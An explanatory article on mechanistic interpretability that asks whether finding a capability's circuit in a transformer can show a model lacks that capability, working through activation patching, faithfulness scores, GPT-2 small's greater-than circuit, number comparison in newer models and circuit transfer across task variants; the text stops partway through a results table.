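# Can locating a capability in a transformer's circuits show that the model lacks it?

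## What a located circuit is, and what it means to lack a capability

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Most of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A central task, called localisation, is to find which components, connections or layers causally affect a behaviour. Researchers have located small groups of components, called circuits, that recall facts, compare numbers or choose the right name to finish a sentence.

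Locating a circuit normally shows that a capability is present, but it could also help show that a model lacks one. A capability is something a model can do across a stated range of inputs, such as saying which of two numbers is larger. Evidence from circuits would be useful because a developer can test a model's answers for months without proving that it lacks a capability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and lists verifying its absence among the tasks that most require examining the model's internals. Whether a located circuit can verify absence depends on how researchers find circuits and on what "lacks" means.

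### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the surname Dursley, which becomes the three tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still study because it is small, has 12 layers.

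The running vector at each token's position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it through attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can bring in a name from the beginning. MLPs transform the information at each position separately, and often retrieve stored facts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Since components only add to the stream, its value after any layer is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs up to that point. A researcher can therefore isolate one component's contribution and replace it.

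The numbers a component produces on a particular input are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Researchers usually measure the logit difference between the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. When the difference is 0, the two answers are equally probable, and each additional unit multiplies the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 2.7.

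Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using unfinished sentences about two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

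### Activation patching

A component can be active during a task without the task depending on it. Activation patching tests for dependence by interfering with the model. In the form that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
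2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component then runs as usual.

Take some invented numbers. Let the measure be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and suppose it comes to 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. Corruption cost the model 4.0 units and the patch won back 3.0 of them:

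recovery = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The researcher repeats the patched run for each component and looks for high scores.

A component can score 0.75 without holding three quarters of the fact. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that a component in a late layer has already read the clean outputs of earlier components, so patching it also brings in their effects. The score can also rise because a patch disrupts the model. A patch that scrambled the model until "Paris" and "Rome" came out equal would raise the difference from −1.0 to 0, giving a recovery of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

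A bigger limitation is that patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out components that deal with the landmark. But if the second prompt is an Italian translation of the first, patching picks out components that track the language and may completely miss the ones that recall the fact, because those do the same thing in both runs.

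The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Earlier work on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and found a clear peak of importance for factual recall in MLPs around layer 16. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment but replaced the subject with a different one instead of adding noise. The peak around layer 16 no longer stood out, and across their settings noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacing the subject did. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it would never enter on real text.

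### Necessity, sufficiency and ablation

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run, as in the Eiffel Tower example, is called denoising. If the right answer comes back, the patched activation was sufficient to restore it, given everything else in that run. Noising is the reverse, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the right answer then disappears, the original activation was necessary.

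These tests can give quite different results for the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single neuron (one unit inside an MLP) responds when both words are there. If the prompt is random words, denoising the head doesn't restore "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron does. With noising, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so this test reveals the whole circuit.

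Redundant components reverse the pattern. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one changes little because the other still supplies it, and a researcher who used only noising might conclude that neither head matters. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where some heads copy a name into the answer only after a researcher knocks out the heads that normally do it. Such backup is usually partial. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, it made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

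Knocking out a component is called ablation, and researchers have to choose what replaces the component's output. One option is zero, but later components may rely on the usual output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name occurs twice but preserves the grammar of the sentence. A third option is the component's output on another input, which amounts to noising. So a claim that the model fails without a component always means that it fails with a particular substitute.

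### Path patching and attribution patching

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component. If an MLP in layer 10 affects the answer, it might write to the logits directly or act only through the MLP in layer 11. Path patching can tell these apart because it restricts the patch to chosen routes. The researcher changes what layer 10 sends straight to the logits and leaves what layer 11 receives untouched. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace the name task backwards from the logits, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of routes. That paper defines localisation as finding where in the network a behaviour arises, which leaves open what the parts compute.

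All this takes a lot of compute, because each component or route needs its own run on each prompt. Attribution patching takes less because it estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes when an activation moves slightly. It multiplies the gradient by the full change in the activation between the two prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once.

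The estimate would be exact if the model's response were linear, but often it is not. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found only a weak correlation between estimated and exact effects (an R² of 0.27), even though the estimates were good enough to beat a slower automated search for circuits. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for the five most important components on each of several tasks, as a share of the range of true effects. The error was 15% to 22% on the name task, depending on the model, and 42% to 69% on factual recall.

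Absence claims are most vulnerable to errors that make an important component look unimportant. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways this happens. An attention head that already gives almost all its weight to one token barely reacts to a small change, so its slope is near zero even where a full swap would matter. A component's positive and negative effects can also cancel out in the estimate. Zhang and Wang report that a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so a circuit made of the top 20 estimates would leave it out.

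Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a few components exactly, measure how far off the estimates were, and adjust the remaining estimates accordingly. On factual completion, this cut the error in components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. Researchers commonly screen all components with estimates and then patch a short list exactly, which catches components that were wrongly shortlisted but not those that were wrongly left out.

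### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for the name task. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, some reduce attention to that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's performance survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compute as

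faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here G is the full model, C is the circuit running with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the model with every component ablated. The function m measures performance, here as the average logit difference on the task. The denominator is the gap in performance between the full model and the empty circuit, and the numerator is the part of that gap that the circuit closes by itself. In the Paris and Rome example, if the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit −1.0 and the circuit 2.6, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4.0, or 0.9.

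This score has no upper or lower bound, so it isn't a percentage. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, note that it goes above 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model and below 0 when it does worse than the empty circuit. A score above 1 is possible because a circuit can leave out components that hurt the model's performance. For example, GPT-2 small has attention heads that make the correct name less likely, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model.

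A faithfulness score also means little without the circuit's size, since a "circuit" containing the entire model scores exactly 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at a range of sizes, starting from 0.1% of the model's connections. Scores also depend on the choice of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in procedure often shift them significantly. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60% to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, and that few circuits are at once small, necessary and sufficient.

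A circuit can also be highly faithful without including everything the model can use for the task. Wang and colleagues treat including everything as a separate property, completeness, and their circuit failed the hardest tests of it.

If the model cannot do a task, the intact model may score hardly better than the ablated one, which leaves the formula's denominator close to zero and makes the ratio uninformative. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses how it does it. GPT-2 small meets this condition on the name task, with an accuracy of 0.92 in their tests, but its accuracy on addition was 0.00, so there is no addition circuit to measure in the usual way. Someone who wants to argue from circuits that a model lacks a capability has to find the circuit on a task where the model succeeds, then see what that circuit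 does on a task where the model fails.

### Three senses of "lacks"

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks a capability or a piece of knowledge. It can mean three things, which require very different evidence.

The weakest sense of lacking a capability is "not shown", which means that the model fails on the prompts researchers tried. For example, GPT-2 small scored zero on addition when Mueller and colleagues asked it for sums of numbers with up to two digits. They used six wordings, gave no worked examples, and took the model's single most likely output as its answer. The score applies only to those questions asked in that way.

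A capability is "not reachable" if no prompt, number of samples or amount of written reasoning within a stated budget brings it out. Suppose a team tries 5,000 phrasings of the addition questions, many with worked examples, draws 100 answers to each, and allows up to 1,000 words of working. If the model still does no better than guessing, addition is not reachable on that budget. A larger budget might bring it out, although statistics can put a limit on how often the model could succeed without the tests having shown it.

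In the strongest sense, "not contained", changing the model's activations or briefly training it brings out the capability no better than in a comparable model that never learned it. The comparison is needed because training can teach a capability as well as uncover one. For example, a researcher might compare two models of the same design, only one of which was trained on documents giving the birthplace of a fictional explorer. The researcher patches activations in both and briefly trains both to answer questions about other explorers. If the model trained on the documents still names the right town no more often than the other, it does not contain the fact.

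If a model does not contain a capability, prompting normally cannot elicit it, and a capability that prompting cannot elicit will not appear on ordinary prompts. Neither converse holds. A model may fail every plain question but succeed when it can write out its reasoning, or fail with every prompt but succeed after one patch.

### The inference and its premises

The argument from circuits to absence has this form:

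1. Circuit C performs X on task A.
2. On task B, C is idle or ineffective.
3. So the model lacks X on B, or lacks X altogether.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a natural candidate for a circuit that could show that a model lacks a capability. When GPT-2 small completes a sentence about a war, the circuit makes it choose an end year later than the start year. The model fails when the sentence calls for an earlier year.

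"Idle" and "ineffective" describe different observations. An idle circuit has low engagement on B, meaning that the model makes little use of it on that input, so patching its components hardly changes the output. An ineffective circuit may be heavily used on B and still not produce the right answer. The conclusion also has two versions, and "the model lacks addition" is a much stronger claim than "the model lacks addition for numbers spelled out in words."

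If the model has failed B's prompts, we already know without a circuit that X is "not shown" on B. The inference is therefore worth making only if it supports "lacks" in the sense of "not reachable" or "not contained".

To get there it needs four premises, none of which appears in the three lines above.

**C was correctly found.** The components in C must be the ones that perform X on A, not a by-product of the corrupted prompt, the choice of ablation or a gradient estimate. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, says that circuit discovery shows only the effect of a chosen ablation on the prompts tested, which is not yet a unique localisation.

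**C is the only mechanism for X.** If the model has another mechanism for X, it could still do X that way while C is inactive. Rai, Geva and Yao point out that the usual workflow relies on the assumption of a single mechanism, because it averages each connection's score over all the prompts in a dataset and returns one circuit.

**The prompts represent the task.** Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, and they warn that an explanation accurate on one dataset will not in general carry over to another. But the inference is about a whole task, such as addition or comparison. So the prompts for A have to be a fair sample of X, and the prompts for B have to be a fair test of whether the model can do X there.

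**Idleness reflects missing ability.** The premise is that C received the input it needed on B and still did not perform X. A circuit in the middle of a model depends on what earlier components deliver to it. For example, an MLP that compares two numbers cannot do so if no attention head has brought the second number to its position.

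## GPT-2's circuit for "greater than" and its failure at "less than"

The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test of all four premises. Hanna and colleagues located it in 2023, traced what its parts do, and then tried the model on eight other kinds of prompt. The model failed on five. The researchers describe it as unable to handle "less than" or "equal to", but their evidence supports a much weaker claim.

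### The year task

The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 small splits 1732 into two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues left out years that are a single token, such as 1700, because the model's input would never normally contain the token "17" followed by "00". They filled the template with 120 nouns for things with a duration, such as "reign" and "voyage".

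Many answers are right here, so comparing one right answer with one wrong answer would miss most of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues instead used all the two-digit years. If YY stands for the last two digits of the start year, then

probability difference = (total probability of years above YY) − (total probability of years up to and including YY)

If the start year is 1732 and a model gives 85% of its probability to the numbers 33 to 99, 5% to the numbers 00 to 32, and 10% to other tokens, its probability difference is 85% minus 5%, or 80%. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, and its most likely answer was always a valid year. The probabilities dropped off 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because the wars and reigns in its training data rarely lasted longer.

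A model that always answered "99" would also score well on this measure, so the researchers also subtracted the probability of the year just before YY from the probability of the year just after it. The difference averaged 6.0%, so the output did depend on the start year.

### Searching backwards from the logits

For the corrupted prompts, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that responds to the start year will then favour any year above 01, including many that are wrong for the original sentence.

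They began at the output, using path patching to corrupt only the direct route from each head and MLP to the logits. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9; the layers run from 0 to 11). Since MLPs cannot fetch the start year from earlier in the sentence, the researchers went back a step and asked what each of the four MLPs relied on:

- MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it.
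- MLP 10 relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
- MLP 9 relied mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
- MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

That gives a circuit of seven heads and four MLPs. On a poster about the work, Hanna and colleagues list an eighth head, 6.1.

The researchers converted each component's output directly into token scores to see what it does. The attention heads attend to the start year and raise the score of that same number at the end of the sentence, which gives the MLPs the number to compare against. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of the years above it, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of those. MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs. Corrupting its direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its routes through other MLPs.

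No single neuron in MLP 10 can do the comparison, because each one favours a fixed pattern of years and the start year changes only how strongly. Adding up the outputs of the ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons gives a rough version of greater-than, and including more neurons makes the cutoff sharper.

Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by giving it the real start year and the rest of the model "01". The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's score. When they instead gave the circuit "01" and the rest of the model the real year, the difference fell to −36.6%. The score is negative because the model behaves as if the war had begun in 1701, not because it had switched to "less than". If the war really began in 1760, most of the years the model now favours are too early.

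The original and corrupted prompts in each pair both contain the words "lasted from" and "to", so patching cannot reveal a component that detects from those words that a later year is needed. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small picks a later year, but not how it determines that the sentence calls for one.

It is also unclear in what form the MLPs receive the start year. Hanna and colleagues found that the start years lined up in order when they plotted activations along the two directions of greatest variation. Removing those directions barely affected performance, so the model doesn't seem to depend on this apparent number line. They then used LEACE to erase all the information about the start year that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs. (A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from activations.) The probability difference fell only from 81.7%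 to 64.7%. Either the MLPs can use the year in a form that a linear probe misses, or it reaches them by another route. In both cases, failing to find the year in those heads with a probe would be poor evidence that the model lacked it.

### Do other methods find the same components?

The first premise of the inference is that the circuit was correctly identified. Several groups have since looked for it using other methods, and they agree more on its central components than on its peripheral ones.

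*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced an automated search, re-implements the circuit and reports a probability difference of 72% for it on 100 sentences, compared with 84% for the full model. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) replaced MLPs with more readable substitutes and confirmed that MLP 10 matters and that head 9.1 feeds it information about two-digit numbers.

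Other searches produced different circuits that worked about as well. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a smaller circuit with comparable performance. With all the MLPs left in place, the heads selected by the automated method in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) scored 0.761, and the eight heads on Hanna and colleagues' poster scored 0.768.

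Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tried to do without corrupted prompts by taking single runs of GPT-2 small and dividing the credit for the answer among the components that fed into it. They checked four of the 2023 claims about which components rely on which. Each claim names a group of components, and each group's best member ranked in the top four once they excluded layer 0, whose components get high credit on every prompt. This test is lenient because it counts only the best member. For MLP 8, the best of the six named heads ranked 2nd out of 60 candidates, but the best of six heads picked at random would rank about 9th on average. Another of the six, head 8.8, ranked 31st. That doesn't prove it unimportant, because a component can contribute little and still be necessary.

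Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compared gradients across paraphrases of the same prompt. Out of twelve tasks, their method grouped the year task with a version about prices, and it identified two heads, 9.1 and 10.7, as specific to that pair. Head 10.7 isn't in the 2023 circuit. Restoring both heads' contributions raised the logit difference by 0.32 on years and 0.40 on prices, but didn't raise it on any of the other ten tasks. Restoring nine general-purpose components, which all twelve tasks use, raised it by 0.99 on years.

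Head 9.1 has a counterpart in DistilGPT-2, a model with half as many layers that was trained to imitate GPT-2. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT-2 gets 87.3% of year sentences right, against 94.0% for GPT-2. DistilGPT-2's head 4.1 attends to the prompt in nearly the same pattern as GPT-2's head 9.1, with an average correlation of 0.945. This shows that the two heads attend to the same tokens, but doesn't establish that they process those tokens in the same way.

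The evidence that head 9.1 and the late MLPs belong to the circuit is strong, but whether several other heads belong depends on the method used. This is enough to explain how GPT-2 small does the year task. It is weaker evidence that the model has no other way to compare numbers, since none of these methods searched for every mechanism it might have.

### Eight other prompts

To test whether their circuit computes greater-than in general or only for durations, Hanna and colleagues tried eight other prompts that also end partway through a number. On each prompt where the circuit was in use, they ablated everything outside it and measured how much of the model's performance survived. This is the recovery shown in the table.

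| Prompt | Right answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Year circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | In use, 98.8% recovery |
| The price of that watch ranges from $17YY to $17 | Above YY | Above YY | In use, 88.9% recovery |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | In use, 67.8% recovery |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | In use, over 90% recovery |
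| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | In use, over 90% recovery |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | YY | Not in use |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Below YY | Spread evenly around YY | Not in use |
| 1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17 | 05 | Often one more than the last number | Not in use |

The circuit carries over to the first three prompts, though less completely to the number sequence, where the model also uses MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding them to the circuit raises recovery from 67.8% to 90.3%. A researcher who ran only the original circuit on sequences would have underestimated how well GPT-2 small can handle them.

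In the next two prompts, the circuit operates where it shouldn't. A war that ended in 1763 must have started earlier, and BC dates count down, but GPT-2 small predicts a larger number both times. The circuit is strongly engaged but produces the wrong answer, so in the terms of the inference it is ineffective but not idle.

GPT-2 small may use this circuit by default. In another test, Hanna and colleagues gave the model random sequences of years. After short sequences, it mostly chose a number above the last one, using the same circuit. The share of smaller numbers rose steadily as the sequences got longer, reaching half at 20 numbers.

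The researchers say that GPT-2 small relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs for the last three prompts. They publish patching results for the other five prompts but only output probabilities for these three, so it's hard to judge how much of the circuit, if any, the model still used.

The "smaller than" prompt is the most useful for this question because, despite its wording, it is a greater-than task. To make "1732 is smaller than 17" true, the model must complete it with a number above 32, which is what the circuit provides on the year task. GPT-2 small repeats 32 instead. Hanna and colleagues note that the circuit could have solved this task.

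GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit is inactive on the "smaller than" prompt, but that does not show that the model lacks greater-than altogether. The circuit performs greater-than on year sentences, and the model can pick later years and higher prices. The problem more likely lies in earlier components that should detect which operation a sentence requires and activate the circuit. The 2023 search could not have found those components because its paired prompts always required the same operation.

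The model may still lack the greater-than ability for sentences of this kind, but its wrong answers were already enough to classify the ability as "not shown". The inactive circuit only helps to explain why the model fails.

### How far the failures support "cannot"

Hanna and colleagues use GPT-2 small's failures at "less than" and "equal to" as evidence about what its "greater than" circuit is. If the model had a general understanding of numbers, it ought to handle these related operations too. Since it doesn't, they place its ability somewhere between memorisation and general mathematics. The model's success at some comparisons and failure at others may be enough to support that conclusion, but a claim that it *cannot* do the others needs more evidence.

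Only three of the eight prompts require a smaller number: the reversed war, the dates BC and the descending sequence. None directly requires an equal number. The closest is the sequence that goes up in twos, but continuing it means finding the step and adding it, so a failure there isn't a failure at "equal to". GPT-2 tends to repeat YY after "17YY is smaller than 17", which would be correct if the sentence said "is equal to".

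The three "less than" prompts are also a narrow sample. Hanna and colleagues report no fine-tuning and no prompts with worked examples. They could have put several completed sentences before the reversed one, each with an end year followed by an earlier start year. These examples might have mattered a good deal, since random sequences changed the model's answers just by getting longer. After the descending sequence, which has only five complete numbers, smaller and larger answers were about equally likely, whereas short random sequences mostly led to larger ones. The downward pattern may have had some effect, although the comparison is loose because the two tests used different numbers.

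The evidence shows only that GPT-2 failed at "less than" when prompted in three ways. It doesn't show that the model can't be made to do the task, let alone that it lacks the capability, because the researchers report no wider search for prompts that work and no attempt to elicit the skill through training.

The circuit arguably takes us further, because the researchers saw what happens inside the model on the reversed prompts. The greater-than circuit was running, and it accounted for over 90% of the behaviour. GPT-2 small might still have some weaker tendency towards earlier years that the circuit overrides. Hanna and colleagues found that corrupting the circuit improved performance on the reversed prompts, but this isn't evidence of a hidden "less than" ability. A corrupted component receives "01" and favours everything above 01, including the earlier years that are correct on these prompts,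 so the score would rise even if the model had no such ability.

A more informative experiment would keep the year the same and change only the direction, for example by pairing "started in 1732 and ended in 17" with "ended in 1732 and started in 17". Patching activations between these prompts would show whether any part of the model represents the difference. If the activations encode the direction but the late MLPs don't use it, then the model already has part of what "less than" requires.

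### Comparing two numbers in newer models

More recent models compare ordinary numbers almost perfectly, so they are useful for checking the method. Any circuit search that seems to show they lack this capability must be misleading.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave the year task to three open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters (learned numbers) per token. All three got 99.6% of sentences right. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the end of the sentence to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 4.6 in OLMoE and 0.6 in OLMo. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any model.

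OLMo compares years as accurately as Pythia, but ablating its apparent equivalent of Pythia's five-head mechanism hardly affected its answers. Someone who knew only the Pythia result might see this and wrongly doubt that OLMo could compare years. The ablation did cut OLMo's average logit margin between valid and invalid years from 5.0 to about 3.0, so the five heads contribute something even though accuracy barely changed. In OLMoE, a group of previous-token heads mattered slightly more than the five Xu had selected. Xu chose the heads by where they attend and left out the MLPs, which do the comparing in GPT-2 small, so the experiment doesn't show where OLMo makes its comparison.

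A model can succeed at the year task by always going upwards, but this works less well when the question contains both numbers. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) used questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?", where the model has to answer "No" if the first number is smaller. They tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and all scored at least 98%. For activation patching, they swapped the two numbers, which turns a "Yes" into a "No".

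In four models from Alibaba's Qwen family, they found one or two late heads that seemed to produce the answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, patching the top head recovered 37% of the logit difference, the second 20%, and the third only 7%. When they plotted the residual stream along its two main directions of variation, the "Yes" and "No" cases overlapped before those heads and separated after them.

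They could not find such a circuit in Meta's Llama 3 8B or Google's Gemma 2 9B. In both, "Yes" and "No" had already separated several layers before the top-scoring head, which seemed to be passing on an answer computed earlier. Bhardia and colleagues add that no head stood out sharply in either model. That describes Gemma, whose top three heads scored 8%, 7% and 7%, better than Llama, whose top two scored 23% and 9%. Llama's gap is wider than the one between 22% and 13% in Qwen2.5-7B, which they count among the models with a localised circuit. The early separation of "Yes" and "No" is therefore better evidence than the head scores that Llama works differently.

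Llama and Gemma scored 98.1% and 99.8% on the questions, so failing to locate a circuit is very weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. Bhardia and colleagues suggest that a circuit may exist in these models but be too spread out for their tools to find.

Even within one model, changing the question can point to different components. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with prompts of the form "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They traced the comparison in four steps:

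1. The model represents the size of each number along a single direction in its activations.
2. One head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two representations add together.
3. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, and some compare them within a range.
4. Six neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these partial results into a signal for which number is larger.

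Bhardia and colleagues' top head for Qwen2.5-7B was in layer 18. They used a different version of the model from Hindupur and colleagues and patched heads only at the end of the prompt, whereas Hindupur and colleagues also looked at the position of the second number. Both results could be right if the middle layers compare the numbers and later heads convert the comparison into an answer. But a researcher who had only the layer 18 head could easily conclude that Qwen compares numbers there.

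The Qwen mechanism also computes something different from GPT-2 small's. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The activations had carried the information that the first number was larger, not the number 60. That signal could equally be used to find the smaller of two numbers, although the researchers tested only the maximum. GPT-2 small's late MLPs directly make later years more likely, so their output would be little use for "less than".

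Patching the number directions in Qwen changes the answer, so they have a clear causal effect, unlike the ordered years in GPT-2 small. Hindupur and colleagues claim only that the components they found are sufficient to change the answer. They warn that if those components were removed, the model may still be able to solve the task by other paths.

These models can also fail at comparison when the two numbers are in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models were always right when both numbers were in the same notation. With mixed notation and one worked example in the prompt, they scored between 50% and 70%, where chance is 50%. Llama-2-7B scored 51% because it ignored the numbers and chose whichever position had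 held the right answer in the example. When the researchers swapped the numbers in the example, it switched to the other position.

A linear probe trained on Llama-2-7B's activations picked the larger number 98% of the time, even though the model seems unable to compare numbers in mixed notation when judged on that prompt alone. Probes for the other six models all scored above 93%. The models answered better when the prompt included more worked examples, with the gains levelling off at around five, but they still did no better than chance when the two numbers were very close. Fine-tuning on 8,000 comparisons removed about 80% of the errors and raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 51% to 94%.

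Yuchi and colleagues point out that the probe result shows the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it to answer. The fine-tuning doesn't settle the matter either, since 8,000 examples could have taught the models to read scientific notation, and the study had no comparison model to rule this out.

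## Circuits that change with the wording of a task

GPT-2 small used its greater-than circuit on some wordings and not on others. If circuits often stop working between versions of a task that a model can do perfectly well, an inactive circuit is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

Rai and colleagues measured this on four tasks:

- **Names:** choosing the right name to finish a sentence about two people, as in the work of Wang and colleagues.
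- **Entity binding:** remembering which item is where, such as naming the contents of box D after reading that it holds medicine and that box C holds a rose.
- **Addition:** completing sums such as "10 + 50 =".
- **Sequence completion:** continuing a list of names that has started to repeat.

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some add a third person or more boxes, some rephrase the question, and some replace Mary and John with "Person X" and "Person Y". The rule for finding the answer stays the same. The researchers studied GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They left out any task that a model did badly, so addition was included only for Llama.

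### When a transfer counts as a failure

A circuit transfers if it is found on one set of prompts and remains faithful on another. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They mainly used EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that scores the connections between components, averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Each circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 5% of connections.

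To see whether a circuit transfers from variant A to variant B, they compared two circuits on B's test prompts:

shortfall = (faithfulness of B's own circuit) − (faithfulness of A's circuit)

A small shortfall could be due to the choice of test prompts. The researchers therefore resampled each variant's test prompts twice, measured the same circuit on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. The variant's noise floor is the difference that 95% of the repeats stayed within. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors, which were typically around 0.06.

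For example, the circuit found in GPT-2 small on sentences about Person X and Person Y has a faithfulness of 0.83 on those sentences. The circuit found on sentences with ordinary names scores 0.56 on them. The difference of 0.27 is far above the noise floor of 0.04, so the second circuit fails to transfer. But GPT-2 small picks the right letter in 99.8% of the Person X and Person Y sentences, so the lower score doesn't reflect a missing ability.

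This test is lenient in that it ignores overshooting, so a circuit can pass without matching the model. On lists of three boxes in Qwen, the circuit found on eight-box lists scored 1.55 and the three-box circuit only 0.41, which counts as a successful transfer. The test is strict in another way, because its noise floor covers only the choice of test prompts. Repeating the search on different prompts from the same variant would also give a somewhat different circuit, which the noise floor doesn't account for.

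### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues compared pairs of variants that differ in only one respect, such as the number of people. The table shows how many pairs had circuits that transferred in both directions, in one, or in neither.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
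| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

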